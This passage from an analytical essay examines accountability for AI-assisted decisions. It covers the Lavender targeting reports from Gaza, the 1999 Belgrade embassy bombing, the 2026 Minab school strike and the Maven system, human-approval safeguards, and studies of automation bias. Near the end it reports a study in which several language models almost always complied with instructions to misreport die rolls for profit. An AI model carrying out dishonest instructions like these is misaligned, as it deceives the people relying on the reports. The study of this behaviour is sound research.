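Crootof, a law professor, also points to a gap in the law. A person who kills civilians by mistake generally isn't guilty of a war crime, and she thinks this is right. But the state may also owe nothing if it has broken no international rule, and neither international nor domestic law gives the victims of an accident a remedy. She would compensate them without requiring anyone to prove a crime or assign blame. Having to pay would give the military another reason to avoid mistakes.

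### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, described a machine-learning system that the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The account came from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender was trained on data about known militants and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. The score was based partly on whether a person often changed phones or was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. In the first weeks of the war, the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

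The number of people it marked depended on the cut-off officers set, and sources said officers lowered the cut-off when they ran short of targets. One source recalled superiors shouting at staff to bring more. No source described a formal quota like Phoenix's, but staff were similarly under pressure to find more targets.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that the system had marked about 90 percent of them correctly. The army then approved the lists for general use. If the sample was representative and the cut-off stayed the same, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants, or had only a loose connection to them. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake.

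Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. The investigation, as quoted by Longreads (2024), found that they typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. One source told +972 that he had "zero added-value as a human". Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man entered his family's home, and the army often bombed the home.

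The investigation also reported preset limits on civilian deaths. Officers could accept killing 15 or 20 civilians when targeting a junior militant, and the army accepted killing more than 100 when targeting some senior commanders.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It described such systems as tools for analysts, who must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) summarises the military's position as saying that the data is only advisory and humans still make the key decisions.

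Both sides agree that a person approved each target, but they disagree about what that person checked. Calling the system an aid doesn't settle this. UnitedHealth makes a similar argument about its medical directors. The military could answer the allegation with records of how long officers spent on each name and how often they rejected one, but it hasn't published any. The investigation relies on a few anonymous officers describing the early part of the war, so it can't show how every unit worked or whether practice later improved.

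### What the software changed and what the orders changed

Before this war, according to +972's sources, the army marked only senior commanders for attacks of this kind, and officers investigated each one individually. After 7 October, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. People, not software, gave that order, but officers could not have investigated tens of thousands of people by hand in a few weeks, so the army needed something like Lavender to carry it out that quickly.

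The limits on civilian deaths were also orders. The New York Times, citing its own sources, reported in December 2024 that on the first day of the war the Israeli army had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each. In earlier conflicts, few strikes had endangered even 10. An officer quoted in The New American's *Der Spiegel Reveals Loose Standards Needed for Drone Assassination* said the rule of thumb in Afghanistan was that the commander in Kabul decided on strikes expected to kill up to 10 civilians. The Israeli order therefore allowed more deaths and let lower-ranking officers make the decision.

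A rough calculation suggests how many civilian deaths each change could prevent. If 100 strikes on supposed junior militants each kill 15 bystanders, the lower of the reported limits, and the list is wrong about 10 of the targets, the strikes kill 1,500 bystanders and 10 misidentified people. A perfect system would avoid the 10 mistaken strikes, saving the 10 misidentified people and 150 bystanders, or about 11 percent of the 1,510 civilians killed. If the army had kept the faulty list but allowed only strikes expected to kill no more than one bystander, at most 110 civilians would have died, assuming its forecasts were right.

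The real strikes did not all reach the limit, so these numbers don't estimate the actual toll. The calculation also separates the software from the orders, though each made the other more deadly. A permissive limit does less damage if an army has only 50 targets, and a long list does less if officers may strike only when no family is at home. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the targeting systems, together with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, wiped out entire families. Still, the calculation suggests that a debate about Lavender's error rate alone would miss most of the harm. The Dutch benefits model also added to harm that came mainly from rules people had written.

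A preset limit also raises a legal problem. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and someone must judge this for each attack. An army can use a number to decide which strikes need a senior officer's approval, but if officers treat everything below it as permitted, the number replaces that judgement. The person who set the number has then made part of the decision about every family without knowing anything about them.

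### Who was killed, and did AI choose them?

Later reporting raised doubts about how the Israeli army counted the dead. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that, as of May, an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by that time, so named fighters made up 17 percent of the total. The military disputed the figures. The true share of fighters could be higher, because the database would leave out any whom Israel hadn't identified. But a count of this kind requires the army to name the militants it killed, whereas the American practice reported in 2012 left it to others to prove the dead innocent.

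When a procedure includes AI, investigators also have to find out whether the AI played any part. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near a parked car. That month a US Central Command official said that Maven, an AI system that analyses images, had helped identify targets for the wave of more than 85 strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence that didn't explain how it had happened. His brother says the military paid them nothing.

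*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that a spokesperson, asked whether AI had contributed to the strike, said there was no indication that it was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology behind the choice of target. The electronic target folders that McNeal described already record who approved a target and at what step. They could also record which software suggested the target and what the reviewer opened before approving it.

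## Outdated target databases in Belgrade in 1999 and Minab in 2026

A full record of approvals is little help if everyone who approved a target relied on the same outdated database entry. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which had moved to a building that the military's databases didn't list as an embassy. In February 2026 American missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab that a target database still listed as a military facility. Both times somebody in the US government had the correct information, but it never reached the people choosing targets. By 2026 the military was preparing its strikes with Maven, an AI-based system, so comparing the two cases helps separate what the software added from a weakness that existed before it.

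### An address without coordinates

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 over its repression in Kosovo. General Wesley Clark, the alliance's commander, demanded 2,000 targets. The CIA proposed only one in the war, the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026) describes how analysts had the agency's street address but no coordinates, so they estimated its position from three outdated maps. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later explained that an officer had compared house numbers on different streets, a technique that may find the right neighbourhood but not the right building. The position was 440 metres off, and the bombs killed three Chinese journalists.

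Eleven weeks later John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, explained the procedure to Congress in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999). He said the president's guidance was clear and the bomber crew did exactly what it was told. The mistake arose while staff were preparing the target folder, which left out how the analyst had found the location. Senior officers then asked whether the procurement agency was a legitimate target and how many bystanders a strike might hurt. They did not normally ask whether the folder had the right building, because they assumed somebody had already confirmed it. Hamre thought they would have objected if the folder had included the analyst's method.

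The list of places that nobody was allowed to attack also depended on out-of-date databases. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's facilities database did not have the new address, so checking the target against the list turned up no conflict. Hamre said that a few people in the government knew where the embassy really was, and that nobody had consulted them.

### Reviews that relied on one another

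Jon Lindsay, a scholar who served as a navy intelligence officer during the Kosovo war, calls this circular reporting. In the passages Baker quotes, Lindsay explains that each validation relied on the one before it. As the supporting documents accumulated, they repeated a single error and "created the illusion of multiple validations." On its briefing slide, the embassy looked as well vetted as the hundreds of targets that NATO hit correctly.

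As with the kill lists, extra reviews added little because they didn't draw on separate evidence. Independent verification in Belgrade would have meant asking a diplomat who had been to the embassy. Extra reviews may even do harm, since a reviewer who sees four earlier approvals has less reason to check for herself. Lindsay later found the same pressure in special operations in Iraq, where the more effort a team had put into finding someone, the harder it became for anybody to question whether he was the right person.

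One analyst doubted that this was the right building, and he phoned headquarters on the night of the strike. Somebody asked him about collateral damage, meaning harm to bystanders. That question didn't cover his doubt, he couldn't put a concern about bystanders into words, and the strike went ahead. A better rule would have postponed the strike until someone had resolved his doubt. Waiting would have done little harm, because a procurement office was not going to move overnight.

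Hamre told Congress that this was the only target out of 900 that staff had misidentified while preparing a folder, and that the system had worked for 99.9 percent of targets. That figure was provisional, because the Pentagon didn't yet know whether a person or a machine was at fault in 14 of the 30 cases where the campaign had caused unintended damage. This mistake was also easier to discover because the victim was China. If NATO had bombed the wrong warehouse, it might have counted the strike as a success.

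The American air force made a similar mistake for years in the Vietnam War. In a programme called Igloo White, it scattered some 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and computers used the signals to predict where truck convoys would be. The sensors couldn't distinguish trucks from ox carts, and the North Vietnamese fooled them with recordings of engines. The air force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks, but reconnaissance flights couldn't find the wrecks. Baker notes that, according to the CIA, the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam.

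### Who answered for the embassy

Unusually, two agencies each accepted blame for the Belgrade bombing. Tenet called the bombing an intelligence error. Hamre disagreed, saying the error was the Defense Department's because it dropped the bombs. He found no intentional wrongdoing and proposed fixing the procedures instead of punishing people for honest mistakes.

Even so, in April 2000 Tenet dismissed one CIA officer and reprimanded six others. The United States also paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building. By the three conditions for responsibility, this is one of the better outcomes such procedures have had, since officials explained the decision, had the power to change how they made the next one, and in a few cases lost something. But the only people known to have been penalized worked for the agency that had proposed the target.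 Reviewers elsewhere had followed normal practice when they let the target through, and that practice was much of the problem.

Hamre promised that the system would change and suggested two fixes. The first was to state in each folder how the analyst had located the target, with higher standards for office buildings in cities. This would probably have saved the embassy, but it would not have helped in Minab, where the location was right and only the building's use had changed. The second was to keep the databases up to date.

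### Slower shifts over Iraq

Four years later, the invasion of Iraq allowed a rough comparison between faster and slower approval. British officers led some shifts at the centre that directed air operations, and Americans led others. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe studied how the centre handled urgent targets. According to Baker, he found that American leaders pressed ahead, while the British stopped to reconsider the risks and benefits before approving a strike. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant collateral damage. Fyfe credited the British with "a very positive dampening effect" on the pace of operations.

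The comparison is observational, because nobody assigned targets to shifts at random. The British also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so they may have approved fewer or safer strikes, and the extra time may have mattered less than the rules. Chance could also explain the difference. If, for example, British officers led one shift in three and the campaign produced four serious incidents, chance alone would put all four on American-led shifts about 20 percent of the time. A stronger study would compare incidents per strike for similar targets.

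Waiting can also make a strike less accurate if the target moves. Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's targeting of Iraqi leaders in 2003, recommended 50 strikes, and none killed its intended target. Baker blames a cycle so fast that nobody could discover it was hitting the wrong buildings. But a report of where a leader is sleeping gets less reliable by the hour, so a longer review might have made some of those strikes even less accurate. Delay makes more sense for a building, which stays where it is, because the extra time can go into finding out what it is now.

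### How a school stayed on a target list

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, opposite a naval base that appears to have been the intended target.

The fullest account of the American mistake is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and his headline is stronger than the findings, which list outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside overreliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles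 Times report, describes the same database failure.

| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | New walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base | The target database lists a military facility |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | No change |
| 2019 | The school is still there | An analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database |
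| February 2026 | Children are in class | The target database still lists a military facility |

Baker adds that nobody had updated the entry since at least 2013. Staff reviewed the building several times in those years without correcting the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, more than twenty years after Hamre's promise about databases.

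The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. If so, their age can't fully explain the mistake, because an image from 2018 already showed a playground. Somebody had to look at the pictures and ask what the building was, and a reviewer who had read "military facility" in the database had little reason to do that. The analyst in 2019 did ask but, like the man who phoned headquarters about Belgrade, had no dependable way under the procedure to stop a strike.

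Public sources could also have corrected the entry, since the school appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings. Targeting doctrine provides for a separate, optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence, called target vetting. It is unclear whether US Central Command, which ran the campaign, asked for vetting in this case. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

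Counts of the dead differ. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Bloomberg figures are more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iran puts the toll at 168, according to *Iran vows to 'neither forgive nor forget' as trial probes US massacre* (2026) from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Baker puts it at 175 to 180. The research group Airwars compiled the names and ages of the dead, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* states that the strike killed more than 100 schoolchildren.

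### What Maven does

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because analysts had far more drone video than they could watch. Google dropped out in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. Every regional command now uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

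Baker pieced together how Maven works from product demonstrations and training material. Maven combines satellite images, radar, drone video and intelligence reports on one map. Staff used to switch between eight or nine programs to see them. Computer vision software marks possible objects and attaches a confidence level to each. With three clicks, an operator turns a mark on the map into a formal detection. The target then moves across a screen of columns, one for each stage of the decision, like a task on an office planning board. Maven ranks the aircraft and weapons that could attack the target, and an officer chooses from them. The plan then goes to another officer for approval or straight to execution, depending on who is using the system.

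Targeting takes far fewer people than before. About 2,000 people worked on it for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in army exercises 20 soldiers with Maven handled the same volume. By 2024 the army's goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of the 20 soldiers 72 seconds per decision. Baker suggests that at this rate nobody would have searched the internet for the school. But 1,000 an hour was a goal for exercises. In Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and many had been on lists for years. The time available for each target is unknown, though Bloomberg's sources said that work which used to take staff hours now took minutes.

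The pace was still much higher than in 1999, when NATO attacked about 900 targets in 78 days, or about 12 a day. If one target in 900 is a terrible mistake, a campaign at NATO's pace makes one such mistake in eleven weeks, and a campaign at the pace of the first day in Iran makes about one a day. This would be true even if Maven were as accurate as the staff of 1999.

Maven's accuracy at identifying objects has little bearing on Minab, because the compound had been in the database for years and nobody needed the software to detect it. People often cite Pentagon data, published in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. The software may well have improved since.

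### The argument about Claude

Much of the public argument was about a different program, the language model in Maven, which at the time of the strike was Anthropic's Claude. Many people wondered whether Claude had picked the school. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. Baker writes that no language model in Maven detects targets or matches weapons to them, and that Palantir added language models in late 2024, years after the core system began running. He also points out that the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI within hours of blacklisting Anthropic, which suggests that it considered the language model replaceable.

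These accounts may differ partly over what it means to suggest a target. A model that summarises a list of known sites and puts the most urgent first has suggested targets in one sense, though it has not found any new ones. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven as a whole to identify top-priority targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The system's logs would show whether a language model ever ranked or summarised the Minab entry. Even if one did, the error was already in the entry.

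Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who built the target list. They say the compound was a "deliberate" target, chosen long in advance, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If the reviewers had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare new satellite images with old ones. That comparison could have exposed the change, but it depended on somebody already suspecting a problem. The military would have done better to run it on every target by default.

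### Staff who expected the software to object

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Bloomberg's sources. It did not flag the Minab entry. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

In 1999 senior officers assumed that other people had confirmed the building's location. In 2026 some staff assumed that Maven had checked whether the intelligence was current, but the company that made it didn't regard this as its job. The staff and the company may both be sincere, which makes the arrangement dangerous. A colleague who receives a folder can say that she hasn't checked it, but a screen that combines many sources in one tidy display may look as if it has reconciled them. Staff took the lack of a warning as a sign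 that the entry was sound. This differs from automation bias in the usual sense, because Maven had not given a wrong answer that people accepted.

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. The update shows that the check was technically possible. Somebody at the Pentagon could have asked for it before the war, or at least told staff that Maven didn't do it. Erfan goes too far in treating the update as close to an admission, since a company may add a useful feature that it never owed anyone. For that reason, American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence.

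Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them." He thinks AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up the old error of leaving false assumptions unchallenged. But software could also check those assumptions independently by comparing every target with public maps and business listings, provided that those sources weren't used to build the target database. There would be false alarms, since listings go out of date too. But if the software flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, people would only have to investigate those 50, and commanders could attack the rest first.

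### Does blaming AI let people hide?

Baker's main complaint is that calling the strike an AI problem gives the human decisions behind it, and the people who made them, "a place to hide". Within days of the strike, members of Congress asked how far the military had used AI, and journalists asked whether Claude could be trusted. He argues that these questions crowded out others about those decisions. People decided to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, and to treat deliberation as a delay to be removed. The president started a war that Congress had not authorised, and Congress did not stop it.

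He is persuasive about Claude, because the wrong entry was years older than any language model in Maven, and debating whether a chatbot hallucinated could not have corrected it. His argument also fits Thompson's advice to look for the individuals who contributed.

One could answer that Maven caused both the speed and the misplaced reliance, so blaming it is partly correct. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the material behind each target. He also warned that because software now does so much of the combining of intelligence, a flaw in its design can have outsized effects. A commander can only order a pace that his organisation can sustain, and Maven made a faster pace sustainable. If staff had used separate programs, they would have had no single system to trust to catch outdated data.

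Baker would accept much of this, since he is criticizing the fixation on Claude and blames Maven for compressing the process and removing people from it. The remaining disagreement is about whether the technology forced leaders to make those changes. The figures from 2003 suggest that it did not. The Pentagon could already run an enormous air campaign with 2,000 people on targeting, so Maven mainly offered the same volume with fewer staff. Leaders could have kept the staff and used the time Maven saved to check old entries. They chose more speed and fewer people, though software sold on its speed made that choice much easier.

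It's hard to see what the United States would have lost by waiting until the second week to strike the compound. The good military reasons for striking air defences and commanders all at once, before they can disperse, apply less to a walled compound that had been on a list for years. O'Connor reports that by July the head of Central Command was telling Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", and the war was still going on in late November.

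### The civilian harm plan and its dismantling

The Pentagon's civilian harm plan, adopted in August 2022 after the Kabul strike, covered this kind of failure. It set up a centre to study how civilians come to harm and placed specialists in the regional commands. Some teams were to work out where civilians live, study and work near possible targets, and others were to challenge assumptions before a strike. The plan also called for better records of harm so that commanders could learn from them.

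Under Defense Secretary Hegseth, the Pentagon later cut these staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 department-wide. Bloomberg's sources said that the team at Central Command went from ten people to one, and that no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site. The office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI was also understaffed. GAO found that it had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, the month of the strike, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

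By a rough calculation, the full team might have had time to save the school. Ten people working two 12-hour days before the attack would have had 240 hours for 1,000 targets, or about 14 minutes per target, which is enough to look up a building on a public map. One person would have had less than a minute and a half per target. The team would also have needed access to the target list and the authority to remove an entry.

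But the cuts don't prove that the team would have caught the mistake. The plan was in force for more than two years while the database entry stayed wrong. Its staff may have had no reason to look at Minab before a war was likely, and correcting the database was the Defense Intelligence Agency's job. A single strike also can't show whether civilian harm became more frequent after the staff left. Someone would have to compare the number of wrongly identified targets per thousand strikes before and after the cuts, in similar campaigns and using the same counting method, and the cuts removed many of the people who would have done the counting.

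Evidence on whether AI reduces civilian harm has a similar problem. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the technology arrived, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI makes strikes safer. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the increase, because President Trump loosened the rules for strikes outside war zones in 2017, the year Maven began.

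### Nine months without a published finding

Eleven weeks after the embassy bombing, Hamre explained it to Congress and identified the stage at which it went wrong. On 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the Minab strike, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American, according to Bloomberg's sources, while President Trump publicly suggested that Iran was to blame. In March, officials had already told reporters that a preliminary inquiry pointed to outdated targeting data. By September, the full report had been nearly complete for months.

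In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. The inspectors general of three government bodies have announced a broad review of the war (Brest, 2026, *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*). An Iranian court is hearing a case about the strike, and Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) reports that Iran's government has submitted evidence to courts abroad. That court can't make the Pentagon hand over its records, and American courts seldom let foreigners sue over military operations.

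The two inquiries differ partly because of who the victims were, which has nothing to do with AI. China was a nuclear power with a seat on the UN Security Council, and the United States wanted to repair relations with it. The families in Minab live in a country that the United States is still fighting.

A rule could make the response less dependent on the victims' influence. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that nothing requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit or account publicly after grave civilian harm. Most commanders would not accept stopping a whole air campaign in the middle of a war, but they might accept a narrower rule that holds back fixed targets with old database entries until someone has checked them against a second source. By O'Connor's count, the number of targets struck rose from just over 1,000 after the first day to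 13,000 after a month. If staff knew within hours whose missiles had hit the school, they could have begun rechecking the old entries that same day, and the unreleased report should record whether anyone did.

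## Does human approval restore responsibility?

Officers approved the Minab strike, physicians sign insurance denials and judges set bail. Lawmakers worried about AI decisions often require this kind of human approval. They assume that a person who can say no will catch the system's mistakes and answer for the result. Researchers have tested the first assumption many times, mostly by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. The second depends on whether the approver had real control. If she didn't, the public can blame her, but her approval doesn't make anyone responsible.

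### What an approver needs

An approver can catch a mistake only if she has time to look at the case and some information that didn't come from the system. If she finds one, she needs the authority to refuse, and refusing must not leave her worse off than agreeing. Approvers lacked independent information in Belgrade and authority in Australian aged care. If the reports are right, they lacked time in Gaza and protection from penalties for refusing at naviHealth.

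Time is the easiest of the four to check, because it takes only a division:

minutes per case = reviewers × minutes each has for review ÷ cases to review

Suppose a benefits office's software flags 2,400 claims a week, and five reviewers each have 30 hours a week to check them. That gives them 3 minutes 45 seconds per claim. If a proper check, including a call to an employer, takes 15 minutes, the team can properly check 600 claims and only glance at the other 1,800. Say one flag in ten is wrong, and a proper check catches 80 percent of the wrong ones while a glance catches 10 percent. The team then finds 48 mistakes in the first group and 18 in the second, so it misses 174 of the 240, even though all 2,400 claims carry a signature. To check every flagged claim properly, the office would need 20 reviewers or a stricter cut-off that flags only 600 claims. Anyone could do this calculation for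 a real office if it published its caseload and staffing.

Private companies have the same problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, on Google's spam protection. He said the people who review Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule".

Reviewers need independent information to improve on a system that is more accurate than they are. Suppose a system gets 95 of every 100 yes-or-no cases right, a reviewer gets 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they disagree 140 times, and the system is right in 95 of those disagreements and the reviewer in 45. If she has only a general impression of the file, she does better by always deferring to the system, so her review adds nothing. But she should overrule it if she has a payslip that contradicts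 it. A low refusal rate may therefore mean that reviewers lack independent information, and doesn't prove that they are careless.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is a narrower failing, in which the reviewer has contrary evidence but accepts the machine's answer anyway. Some of the largest effects come from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent. All of them had independent information, because they could see the images themselves.

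Training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group whose recommendations were all sound scored 85 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

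The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap mixes two effects. Some physicians were probably misled, while others may have missed out on help that would have raised their scores. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes a larger experiment with management consultants that did include a group without AI. The consultants were given a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, though careful reading of the interview notes gave the right answer. The AI's advice made them less likely to solve it. About 84 percent of those without AI succeeded, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who had it.

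OpenAI has since released much better models than the ones in these two trials. With a better model, an approver has fewer mistakes to catch but also gets less practice at catching them. Nobody has repeated the trials with the strongest current systems to see which effect matters more.

### Would a person's advice have done the same?

None of these experiments included a human adviser who was equally wrong, so none shows that people trust machines too much. Few studies make this comparison, and those that do have found smaller differences than the term "automation bias" suggests.

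In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate in both groups. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but it still misled them when it was wrong.

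Researchers in the Netherlands ran a similar comparison for public decisions. Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, found the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This tendency to accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence.

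The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public in other ways, and officials may be more careful than usual when they know researchers are watching.

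*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. An approver like this will stop mistakes that look strange to her but let through those that match her intuition.

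These results make older procedures a better guide to the approval stage than one might expect. If people follow a wrong expert about as readily as a wrong algorithm, studying the officers who trusted a target folder in 1999 can help us understand officers who trust an algorithm today. The comparison covers only how readily people follow advice, not how much of it they receive, and an algorithm can produce far more recommendations in a morning than a human adviser can.

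### Setting a goal instead of giving an order

Approvers respond to a machine's output, but other people set its goals, and the way they communicate those goals seems to affect their honesty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average and reporting ten sixes earns 60, so lying could add about 25 cents.

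In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those using a machine gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| How the rolls got reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | about 95% |
| The participant told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| The participant chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
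| The participant set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant had to type that a roll of two should become a six. A participant with the dial only had to turn it towards profit, and the machine generated the false reports. The researchers think this let people cheat without seeing themselves as cheats. They repeated the experiment with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the figures for that half were almost the same as before.

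The dial may explain part of the last drop in honesty. It had seven settings, so if only the most accurate one counted as honest, people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time. The main result also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers, though random settings would raise those too. A switch with two positions would have been a cleaner test.

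Still, the pattern fits what happened in the Phoenix Program and, if the reports are right, at naviHealth. In both, someone senior set a numerical target and left staff to work out how to meet it. The experiment suggests that someone who does this may accept results they would have been ashamed to order in detail. If so, an investigator should ask for the target as well as the written rules, because the rules may contain nothing improper.

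The same researchers also compared machines with human helpers. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty. People didn't clearly ask for more dishonesty from machines than from human helpers. When the instructions called for cheating on every roll, many of the 975 human helpers reported honestly, even though this lost them money. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent. The pattern held when machines received the instructions written for people and people received those written for machines.

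Warnings helped, but vague ones helped least. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of each user's instructions. An organisation could write such specific bans only for abuses it had anticipated. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and later models may refuse more often.

Davies doubted that the Schiphol workers' chance to refuse was ever a real safeguard. The human helpers give some reason to be less pessimistic, although they had no boss and risked only a few cents. An organisation that replaces clerks with software may lose refusals it didn't know it depended on, at steps its rules don't list as approvals.

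### Who feels responsible, and whom others blame

In *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) tested whether people feel less responsible when they share a decision with a computer than when they share it with another person. Participants played a game in which two decision-makers jointly chose how to divide money with others. They reported about the same responsibility and guilt with either partner, and the small difference in how selfishly they chose could have been chance. Sharing a decision may therefore weaken responsibility whether the partner is a person or a machine, as Thompson's problem of many hands would suggest.

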